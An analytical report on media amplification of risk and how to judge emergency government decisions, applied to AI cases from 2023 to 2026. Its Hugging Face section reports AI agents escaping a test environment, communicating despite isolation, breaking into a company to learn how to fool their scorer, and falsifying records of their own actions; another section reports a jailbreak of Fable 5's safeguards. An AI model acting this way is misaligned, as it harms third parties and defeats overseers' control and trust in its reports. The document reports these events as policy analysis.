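# Media amplification and the quality of emergency decisions about AI risk

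## How news of a danger spreads, and how to judge the decision that follows

Media amplification of risk occurs when journalists, and the people who read and quote them, strengthen a danger signal as they pass it on. It matters for AI because officials may learn of a dangerous AI system from the same headlines as everyone else. Does that publicity help them make good emergency decisions, or does it push them into doing too much, too little or the wrong thing? The question is pressing in 2026 because AI companies and outside testers now regularly publish evidence of dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, and governments have to decide within weeks how to respond to some of it.

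Here, an *AI safety finding* is a test result, incident report or disclosure indicating that an AI system did, or could do, something dangerous. An *emergency decision* is a measure that a government takes within hours to weeks, before the evidence is complete, such as ordering a company to withdraw a model.

Some people expect publicity to cause overreaction, in which a frightening story spreads, voters demand action, and a government bans something that was never very dangerous. Others think governments ignore warnings unless publicity makes them act. A third view is that headlines draw officials toward whichever remedy fits the story, even when a different one fits the danger. AI emergencies are few and recent, so much of the evidence on these views has to come from older dangers such as pesticides, contaminated food and reactor accidents. Using that evidence requires an account of how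 a danger signal grows or fades on its way to a government, and a standard for judging the resulting decision.

### The social amplification of risk

The usual account comes from *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which sought to explain why some risks that technical experts call minor set off strong public concern and large economic losses. Experts usually define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. On that definition, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths equals one certain death. Most people also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is, and whether it could turn into a catastrophe.

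The account begins with a *risk event*: an accident, a release of some pollutant, or a report that someone has discovered one. An AI safety finding is a risk event in this sense. News of the event spreads as signals, and one message can contain several kinds of content. For example, a message about air pollution may include the facts that a plant emits so many milligrams a day and that a particular agency measured it. It may also include an inference (the emission is a serious threat to health), an evaluation (it exceeds the allowable level), and symbols such as "big business" or "high technology". Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols is the most powerful way to strengthen or weaken a message.

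Risk signals pass through *amplification stations*, which are people or bodies that receive, alter and pass on the signals. The 1988 list includes the scientist who assesses the risk, the institution that manages it, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders, public agencies, and networks of friends and co-workers. A station can change a signal both when receiving it and when passing it on. People at each station attend to only a fraction of what reaches them. They interpret that fraction with mental shortcuts, attach their own values to it, compare their interpretation with their peers', and then decide whether to tolerate the risk or do something about it.

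Amplification happens in two stages, and the first is the transfer of information. Kasperson and colleagues named four features of the information that matter here: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and the associations its words carry. Volume can raise concern whether or not the reports are accurate, because repeated stories draw attention to one danger and away from others. Balanced coverage may not prevent this, since it is unclear whether reassuring claims can offset frightening ones. Open disagreement among experts tends to raise concern further where the public already fears the risk, because people may infer that nobody knows the facts.

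The later stage is society's response, in which people interpret the news and act on it. Individuals rely on shortcuts and values, political groups take up the issue and harden their positions, and a place or product can acquire a stigma that outlasts the event. The mechanism most relevant to AI is what the 1988 paper calls *signal value*, meaning what an event seems to foretell. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can cause great concern if people take it as a sign that the operators do not understand or control what they are running. This concern is not obviously irrational, because the first failure of a new kind of system is evidence about later failures, even when it does little damage.

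Responses to a danger can have consequences beyond the direct harm, such as lost sales, distrust of an agency, higher insurance costs and new rules. Kasperson and colleagues called these *ripple effects*. In one of their examples, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. Rival French makers were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese, from every producer, fell by more than a quarter. Ripple effects can also change the physical danger. Operators responded to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant with more frequent safety shutdowns and restarts, which are among the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

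The same process can also weaken a danger signal as people and institutions pass it on, which is called *risk attenuation*. The 1988 paper's examples are indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins (carcinogens that occur in peanut butter). Some attenuation is necessary, because nobody could cope with daily life without ignoring most risks most of the time, but it can also leave a serious hazard without a response for years.

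This account helps organise observations but predicts little. Looking back after more than three decades, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, called it a conceptual framework, not a theory. They reported that some critics consider it untestable, which would make it useful only for describing cases after they are over. They also found that most of the literature concerns amplification, although attenuation is just as prevalent. This focus may skew the literature's evidence on whether publicity makes governments overreact.

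The 2022 review describes an experiment in which people passed a message about a risk along a chain of ten, and the message grew shorter and less accurate at each step. Another study in the review found that social media amplified a risk for some audiences while attenuating it for others. Researchers have started to apply the framework to AI. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, an experiment on the use of generative AI for health advice, describes coverage that moves between celebration and caution, with stories about efficiency alongside stories about privacy leaks and false answers. If that is right, the same newspapers may both amplify and attenuate the risks of AI within a single week.

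### The pesticide EDB

Scientists as well as newspapers can distort the news of a danger. The 1988 paper's main example is ethylene dibromide (EDB), a chemical that causes cancer in laboratory animals. Farmers in the United States injected it into soil to kill worms, and millers used it against insects in grain and machinery. Its largest use was in leaded gasoline, where it cleaned lead deposits out of engines. *Ethylene Dibromide* (Simpson 1984), a report by the research service of the US Congress, gives about 230 million pounds a year for gasoline and about 20 million for pesticides.

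At the end of September 1983, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the immediate emergency suspension of EDB as a soil fumigant, citing new evidence that it was contaminating groundwater in several states (EPA, 1983). In February 1984 the agency also suspended its use on grain. According to Kasperson and colleagues, public anxiety about chemicals in food and groundwater had led the agency to concentrate its assessment on those two routes, although its staff knew that leaded gasoline was a significant source of exposure. Risk managers, politicians, reporters and their readers therefore heard from the beginning about cancer from contaminated food and water, but not about exposure through the air.

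So public concern shaped the assessment, which then shaped what the public was concerned about. This didn't require any journalist to exaggerate. The example comes from Harold Sharlin's 1985 report for the EPA. Sharlin (1986), in *EDB*, also examined what the agency told the public about the risks and what people received through television and newspapers.

Simpson records in the congressional report that the EPA set no standard for exposure from gasoline because it considered that exposure insignificant next to agricultural exposure. New York State's own assessment found a significantly greater risk to New Yorkers than the EPA had calculated, partly because the state counted EDB in the surrounding air. On this evidence, the EPA had made a contestable judgement and had not simply left out something everyone knew. The large tonnage in gasoline does not settle who was right, because the risk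 depends on how much of the chemical reaches people's lungs. The narrower point still holds that a choice about which exposures to assess, made before any reporter was involved, decided which danger became news.

The EPA was also badly placed to correct the impression afterwards. Powell (1996), in *The 1983-84 Suspensions of EDB Under FIFRA and the 1989 Asbestos Ban*, a study of how the agency used science, attributes the alarm to outside data that the agency did not control. A senior official had earlier manipulated scientific data to justify lighter regulation, and by Powell's account this left the EPA without the credibility to describe the health risks objectively. In the framework's terms, the EPA was a station that had lost its power to weaken the signal because of the official's earlier conduct.

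Simpson describes how the EDB scare left Florida shops without muffin mixes, cake mixes or grits over the winter holidays, while grocery clerks around Washington checked lot numbers on boxes. Johnson (1988), in *Economic costs of misinforming about risk*, analysed how consumers responded to the news reports and concluded that one can measure the resulting market disruption in money. Johnson's title assumes that the reports misinformed people, but the dates make that harder to accept. By 1973 several studies had reported that EDB caused cancers and mutations in test animals, and the first emergency suspension came ten years later. A decade of attenuation preceded the scare, so people who fear overreaction and people who fear neglect can both cite the case as evidence.

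### Overreaction and underreaction

Judging which of those two errors a government made requires definitions that do not depend on how things turned out. An *overreaction* is a measure whose expected drawbacks, on the evidence available at the time, outweighed the harm it could be expected to prevent. An *underreaction* is a failure to take a measure that the evidence available at the time justified. Available evidence includes what officials could have found out before they had to decide, as well as what they already knew. Otherwise, a government could avoid being judged to have underreacted by choosing not to investigate.

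The following numbers are invented. A company's tests suggest that its AI model might help someone cause a disaster costing $20 billion. The government can order a shutdown, which would halve the chance of the disaster but cost $200 million in lost business and services. If the chance without a shutdown is *p*, the shutdown prevents an expected harm of half of *p* times $20 billion, or *p* times $10 billion. The shutdown is worth its cost only if that amount exceeds $200 million, which means *p* must be greater than 2%.

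Now suppose the evidence supports a chance of 0.5%, but alarming coverage makes officials believe it is 5%. They shut the model down, expecting to prevent $500 million of expected harm for $200 million. The shutdown actually prevents only $50 million of expected harm, so the government has overreacted, at an expected loss of $150 million. If instead the evidence supports 5% but neglect makes officials believe it is 0.5%, they leave the model running. They save $200 million but give up $500 million of protection, so the expected loss from underreacting is $300 million.

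| Chance on the evidence | Chance officials believe | Decision | Expected loss against the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | No shutdown | None |
| 0.5% | 5% (alarm) | Shutdown | $150 million |
| 5% | 5% | Shutdown | None |
| 5% | 0.5% (neglect) | No shutdown | $300 million |

Underreaction causes the larger loss in this table only because of the numbers used. If the shutdown were expensive enough or the disaster small enough, overreaction would be worse. More generally, a distorted estimate leads to the wrong choice when the distortion moves it across the threshold for a shutdown. If publicity raises officials' estimate from 0.5% to 1.5%, they are wrong by a factor of three but still make the right choice about the shutdown. If it raises the estimate from 3% to 30%, they are wrong by a factor of ten but still choose correctly between shutting down and doing nothing. Evidence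 that coverage exaggerated a danger therefore isn't enough to show that it caused a bad decision.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was justified. In the example, no disaster follows 97.5% of justified shutdowns (which cut the risk from 5% to 2.5%) and 99.75% of unjustified ones (which cut it from 0.5% to 0.25%). An observer who sees no disaster after a shutdown therefore learns almost nothing about which kind it was. Neglect is almost as hard to detect, because a government that wrongly ignores a 5% danger still avoids disaster 95% of the time.

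People still tend to judge decisions by their outcomes. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions and monetary gambles made under uncertainty. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had, yet they rated the thinking as better, or the person as more competent, when the result was good than when it was bad. The first study had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication, reported the effect with 692. The participants were students and online volunteers rating short descriptions, so these results don't show whether a parliamentary inquiry with months to study the files would judge better. However, such an inquiry usually exists only because something went wrong, and knowing that could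 bias its judgment too.

Outcomes provide some evidence about whether officials estimated the risk well. If the disaster strikes after officials have left the model running, that result was ten times as likely under a 5% chance as under a 0.5% chance, so everyone should doubt the low estimate more. Over many decisions, the number of disasters is a fair test of the estimates. But there are too few AI emergencies for that, so each decision has to be judged mainly on what officials knew at the time.

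### Four questions for every case

In real cases the probability and the price are rarely known, so we also need tests that an outsider can apply using the record. A good source is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The precautionary principle is the idea that governments may act against a serious threat before the science is certain. The Commission, the European Union's executive body, wanted to defend early action and also to stop governments from using "precaution" as a cover for protecting their own industries, so it had reason to think about both kinds of error.

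The Commission separated *risk assessment*, the scientific estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is, from *risk management*, the choice of what to do about it, which also weighs costs and values. Precaution belongs to risk management. How much risk a society should accept is, in the Commission's words, "an eminently political responsibility", but politicians should exercise it only after scientists have reported. Four questions follow from the Commission's criteria:

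1. Did the people who decided consult the evidence?
2. Was the measure proportionate, both to the harm and to its own costs?
3. Was it provisional?
4. Did it change when the evidence did?

On evidence, the Commission asked for a scientific evaluation as complete as possible, with the uncertainty identified at each stage. It said officials should not use a lack of proven cause and effect to justify inaction, and should consider a minority scientific view if its holders are credible. A government can therefore act on a suspicion and still pass this test if it asked scientists how strong the suspicion was. The EPA passed in part, because it had a very strong case that EDB caused cancer in animals, covering different species, both sexes and several dose levels. New York disputed its case about where people were exposed to the chemical.

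Proportionality, for the Commission, means that a measure should not aim at zero risk, which is rarely attainable, and that officials should look for less restrictive alternatives that protect equally well. It also means comparing the costs of acting with the costs of not acting. A total ban may be excessive in one case and the only possible response in another. The EDB limits show how far governments can diverge on this with much the same science in front of them. The EPA recommended a maximum of 30 parts per billion in food ready to eat, 150 in flour and mixes, and 900 in raw grain. Florida had by then prohibited the sale of any grain product containing more than 1 part per billion, which was the lowest level that tests could detect. A limit set wherever the instruments give out looks like a search for zero risk. Florida's strictness was less absurd than it sounds, however. Simpson reports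 the EPA's own estimate that a lifetime of drinking water with 1 part per billion of EDB would cause about 1.5 extra cancers per thousand people, when regulators had set limits for several other chemicals at around one in a million or one in a hundred thousand. (People drink far more water than they eat muffins, so the figure does not carry over directly to food.)

The harms of a measure include those of whatever replaces the thing it removes. Simpson notes that the other chemicals approved for fumigating grain had harmful effects very similar to those of EDB. Even a response in proportion to the danger of EDB could have achieved little if millers had switched to one of them.

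The same thing can happen in the invented AI example. Suppose the government could also restrict who may use the model, at a cost of $10 million, and that this would cut the chance of disaster by a quarter. If the evidence supports a 3% chance, the shutdown prevents $300 million of expected harm for $200 million, a gain of $100 million, so it is not an overreaction. The restriction prevents $150 million of expected harm for $10 million, a gain of $140 million. A government that chose the shutdown under pressure from the headlines would have picked the worse remedy without overreacting.

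A *provisional measure* is an emergency measure that officials must review, or that lapses, after a set time. The European Commission used the term more loosely. It followed a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, which lets countries adopt measures provisionally when scientific evidence is insufficient, provided they seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable period. The Commission tied the end of a provisional measure more to the growth of knowledge than to the calendar. That makes sense for a slow hazard whose science may take a decade. But a measure can then outlast its reasons if nobody does the research, which is presumably why the Commission added that budget constraints and political priorities should not excuse long delays.

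The fourth question is what officials did after the order, since they can ignore a review date or promptly end an open-ended measure when new results arrive. Suppose officials ordered the hypothetical shutdown when they estimated the risk at 5%, its $200 million cost builds up evenly over ten weeks, and two weeks of testing lower the estimate to 0.5%. The remaining eight weeks would cost $160 million and prevent at most $50 million of expected harm. The original order was right, but keeping it in force would be an overreaction. The Commission also allowed governments to make the producer responsible for supplying new evidence. This matters for AI because the company that built a model often knows more about it than any regulator does.

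The Commission's other criteria included treating comparable situations alike. It also held that protecting health should outweigh economic considerations, which the arithmetic above leaves out. A government that counts each dollar of prevented harm as worth two dollars of cost would shut the model down at any chance above 1%, instead of the 2% that arithmetic gives.

### Whether there is a true risk to distort

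The idea that publicity pushes risk estimates too high or too low is hard to reconcile with the framework that describes this effect. Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 1988 that there is "no such thing as 'true' (absolute) and 'distorted' (socially determined) risk". On their view, how people think about a danger and respond to it is part of the risk. If so, nobody can say that alarm made a 0.5% chance look like 5%, because there was never a true 0.5% chance, and calling a reaction an "overreaction" only expresses dislike of it.

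The 1988 paper does not hold this position consistently. It opens with a puzzle about risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts", and it warns that attenuation can lead people to underestimate a hazard, which makes sense only if there is an actual level of risk to underestimate. It also claims that social amplification can be a corrective. Technical assessments count deaths and damage but leave out such things as lost trust and unfairness, and a public outcry may force officials to count them. This argument implies that some apparent overreactions were sound, and it deserves serious consideration in each case.

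Steve Rayner criticized the paper in a commentary published the same year, and *Managing the social amplification of risk* (Busby and Onggo, 2012) sets out his complaint. To speak of amplification is to imply an accurate level of risk from which the amplified one departs, which is hard to accept where experts disagree or expertise is lacking. The metaphor also implies that a risk signal exists outside society and is then made louder by it, whereas people in a society produce the signal. Rayner further objected that the framework mixes an electronic image (signals and receivers) with a natural one (ripples in a pond). The mixture hides an ambiguity about whether amplification means more noise about a danger or more danger, which *It was like the Titanic*, an essay on the framework from the James Hutton Institute in Scotland, describes as a choice between "louder" and "riskier". The essay adds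 that the framework has no scale for measuring either. A researcher can count how often people write "Zika" on Twitter, but cannot use the framework to determine how many mentions would be too many.

Arie Rip, another critic from 1988, worried that risk managers who believe the public amplifies risk will concentrate on correcting the public, when the expert assessment may be wrong. Busby and Onggo found something similar when they and colleagues held ten focus groups and a series of interviews about outbreaks of animal disease, including the 2007 bird flu outbreak at Holton in England. Each group held to its own view of the danger and put other views down to exaggeration or complacency. Some participants accused the media of sensationalism, while others, particularly virologists, thought the media played the risk down out of scientific ignorance. Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk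 amplification as an attribution*, concluded that people attribute amplification to one another to explain why they react differently. When Busby and Onggo built this habit into a computer simulation of two actors, the actors' views of the risk moved much further apart.

In 1992 Ortwin Renn, Roger Kasperson and three colleagues replied, in the article that also reported their study of 128 hazard events, that risk is partly an objective property of a hazard and partly a social construct. Whether EDB causes tumours in people who eat it does not depend on what anyone thinks, but how much a society should mind, and which exposures it chooses to look at, are social matters. This seems right, and it answers the strongest version of the objection, but it does not supply the missing scale. Thirty years later, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues summarised a study that had applied the framework to the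 American opioid crisis. The framework helped to explain why the public response was muted before 2011, but the researchers could not use it to judge whether society's responses were appropriate.

The definitions of overreaction and underreaction supply a standard from outside the framework without relying on a true risk. They compare a decision with the evidence that officials had or could have had, and evidence can be good or poor even when nobody knows the truth. The judgment still depends partly on values, but readers can see how much. In the invented example, someone who defends the shutdown at a 0.5% chance must hold that a dollar of prevented harm is worth more than four dollars of cost. Some people might hold that about a catastrophe, and they can argue for it openly.

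The objection still applies when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. If competent assessors put the chance of the AI disaster anywhere between 0.5% and 5%, and the shutdown is worthwhile above 2%, the arithmetic cannot show that either choice was a mistake. Such disagreement is likely to be common with AI, where the feared events have few precedents from which to estimate a rate. A critic can still ask whether officials heard both sets of assessors, chose a measure whose consequences would be tolerable if they were wrong, and reviewed it when the next results came in.

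## AI emergencies from 2023 to 2026 and what governments decided

Governments have made few emergency decisions about AI. In two of the five cases here, an official order led a company to take a leading AI system offline, once in Italy and once worldwide. The other three are a break-in by AI agents, a week of technology failures that many people connected with AI, and a discovery about encryption that two companies reported to the US government before they told the public. All five became widely known, so they cannot show how often officials ignore findings that get no press coverage. For each case, the questions are whether officials consulted the evidence and whether their measure was proportionate, provisional and open to change.

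### Italy's order against ChatGPT, March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a software fault in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Four days later OpenAI disclosed that the fault might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

On 30 March the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He cited the leak, but most of the problems he listed dated from ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, and he saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train the models. The chatbot sometimes gave false information about real people, and nothing stopped young children from using it. The president signed the order alone under an urgency procedure, and the authority's board later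 ratified it. OpenAI had 20 days to respond and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. It blocked access from Italy almost immediately.

In the same week, newspapers around the world reported that Italy had banned ChatGPT and covered an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Italy's order had little to do with the debate over a pause, since none of its grounds concerned dangerous abilities. Legally, the order limited data processing, but OpenAI could comply only by withdrawing ChatGPT from Italy, because a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type.

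Officials had most of the evidence they needed. OpenAI's privacy notice and terms of use were public, and the company had confirmed the leak. But officials did not hear OpenAI's account until a meeting on 5 April, after they had issued the order.

It is harder to judge whether Italy's order was proportionate. OpenAI had already repaired the fault, so the order did not stop a leak in progress. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used GitHub records to compare the hourly output of professional programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for getting around internet restrictions. The order therefore disrupted work at first, and after a few days it probably protected fewer people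 than it appeared to.

On 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions and promised to suspend its order if OpenAI met the main ones by 30 April. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding a clearer notice, a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training, and a step in which users confirmed their age. The Garante gave it until the end of September to build a proper age check. The investigation continued because these changes did not settle whether OpenAI could lawfully train on personal data it had already collected.

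### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Three years later the US government acted against two models because of what they could do. Anthropic, another American AI company, had said in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for a general release. On 9 June it launched two versions of a successor model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests.

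Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a *jailbreak* (a technique for getting past such safeguards) for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. The government learned of it by telephone, apparently before any newspaper had the story. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening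 or the next morning.

At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

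If the press heard of the jailbreak only after this order, headlines about it cannot have prompted the order. Earlier publicity may still have shaped the decision. Anthropic's warnings in April had alarmed foreign governments and American security officials. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US electronic intelligence, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration was also in a long public quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

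Accounts differ on how much warning the government gave Anthropic and what reasons it offered. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. But an official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or pull the model.

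Two news agencies obtained copies of the letter, and their descriptions seem to conflict. Reuters reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

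Both descriptions can be right. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation covering exports that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Lutnick apparently stated the danger in the regulation's general terms and left out the technical finding behind it. So Anthropic got written notice of the legal reason, but got the technical reason only orally, at most some hours earlier. It already knew of the jailbreak from Amazon but, according to a person familiar with the company, did not know that the government saw a threat to national security.

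The public knew even less. When Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government had not released the order or its reasons, so the analysis relied on press reports to infer the legal basis.

Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that it had confirmed that other public models could find them too. Over the next two weeks it repeated the work in Amazon's report on several less capable models, all of which could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. According to Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, the Commerce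 Department's own AI testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The comparison with weaker models is still the right one, because withdrawing Fable 5 prevents little harm if people can get the same help from a model that remains on sale. The best argument for the order is that one modest demonstration doesn't show how far a jailbreak can go, and that Anthropic itself had called the class of model behind Fable 5 too dangerous for general release. I think that supports a pause of a few days for government testers to find out how far the jailbreak could go.

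Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask which technical evaluations the order was based on, whether other models had the same capability, and what would end the restriction. They asked for answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

A narrower remedy existed. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Sacks says the government asked for a fix first. But if Anthropic had only the 90 minutes it describes, or even a full morning, it could hardly have trained and tested a classifier. The order also fits poorly with the European Commission's criterion of treating comparable situations alike. An official told Axios that no other model matched Mythos. That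 may be true of the model's full abilities, but not of those Amazon's technique had exposed.

Lutnick's order applied "until further notice". On 26 June he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

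*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions Lutnick attached to the withdrawal. Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke these commitments. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

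The measure changed within 18 days, after new safeguards and new promises. It is less clear that new evidence changed it, since Anthropic had made its main point, that other models could do the same thing, on the first night. No one settled whether the order was lawful. Mayer Brown noted that the department had long not treated remote access to software as an export, and that a customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada had already sued to overturn the order.

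### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

A month later AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not know which model was responsible, and it had told law enforcement.

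On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing its models' hacking ability internally, with the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and were trying to get its solutions. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and a more capable unreleased model.

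The coverage grew more alarmed after OpenAI came forward. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as an apparent early example of AI running an attack itself, rather than only helping human hackers as it had before. Two days later, Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) called the disclosure "terrifying" and asked whether this was the "Three Mile Island for AI" that some experts had thought it would take to make governments act.

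Members of Congress introduced bills quickly, but the dates don't show that the news caused them. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) records that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure. On 23 July, two members of the House introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, which was three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. The publicity probably won the bill more attention. Six House members also proposed mandatory security audits within days, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. None of these was an emergency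 decision, because a bill has no legal effect until it passes.

Officials had little information beyond the two companies' own posts. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), state laws on AI incidents arguably did not require OpenAI to report this one. Most of the reportable categories require injury, death or enormous damage, and nobody had been hurt. The paper also lists what outsiders could not tell in July, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice.

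On 26 August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It had sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They read messages the agents had sent and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The report answered some questions and changed the account in three respects.

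OpenAI's first post described models pursuing a narrow goal and did not mention cooperation among them. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another, had managed to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents' motive also looked different. Many had tasks that unintended faults in the test had made impossible, so those agents looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer into passing their work. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. Some also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all small.

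The third change concerned which model was responsible. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity and that the unreleased model was the main one involved. If an official had copied the June order on 21 July and forced GPT-5.6 Sol off the market, the order would have removed a public product without addressing most of the problem. OpenAI reported a week later that it had deactivated the unreleased model itself.

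METR's findings have limits, most of which it listed. The investigators had so much data that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR reported that it had flagged every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigation covered 7 to 13 July and left out the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. It also did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know.

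No government is known to have issued an emergency order over the break-in, which raises the question of whether governments underreacted. By 21 July Hugging Face had contained the attack and OpenAI was investigating, which weakens the case for drastic action. The evidence would arguably have supported a narrow order suspending tests of this kind until an outsider had checked the containment, though it is unclear whether any American agency had the power to issue one. Slower measures came later. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

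### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November people looked for an AI emergency, though officials saw none. On 11 November Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world. Over the following days a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA also had failures. The case began with this cluster of failures rather than with an AI safety finding.

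*Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), published on 18 November, attributed the outages to AI in its headline, and its summary line mentioned a spree of panic buying. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, described social media as full of annoyance, jokes and conspiracy theories. Its first version, published on 19 November, said the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. Microsoft partly blamed a failed server upgrade and said that AI was not the cause. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals or other hostile actors had caused them.

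AI did contribute indirectly. AI tools now find software flaws faster, so organisations hurry to patch them, and hurried patches can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. "AI is raising the stakes" is therefore a fair description of November, but "AI-driven outages" suggests an attacker or a malfunctioning model, and nobody had found either. By 25 November, Grantham-Philips and colleagues had added a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system to their opening list of disruptions. The attack was real, but listing it there could easily make the earlier failures look like attacks too.

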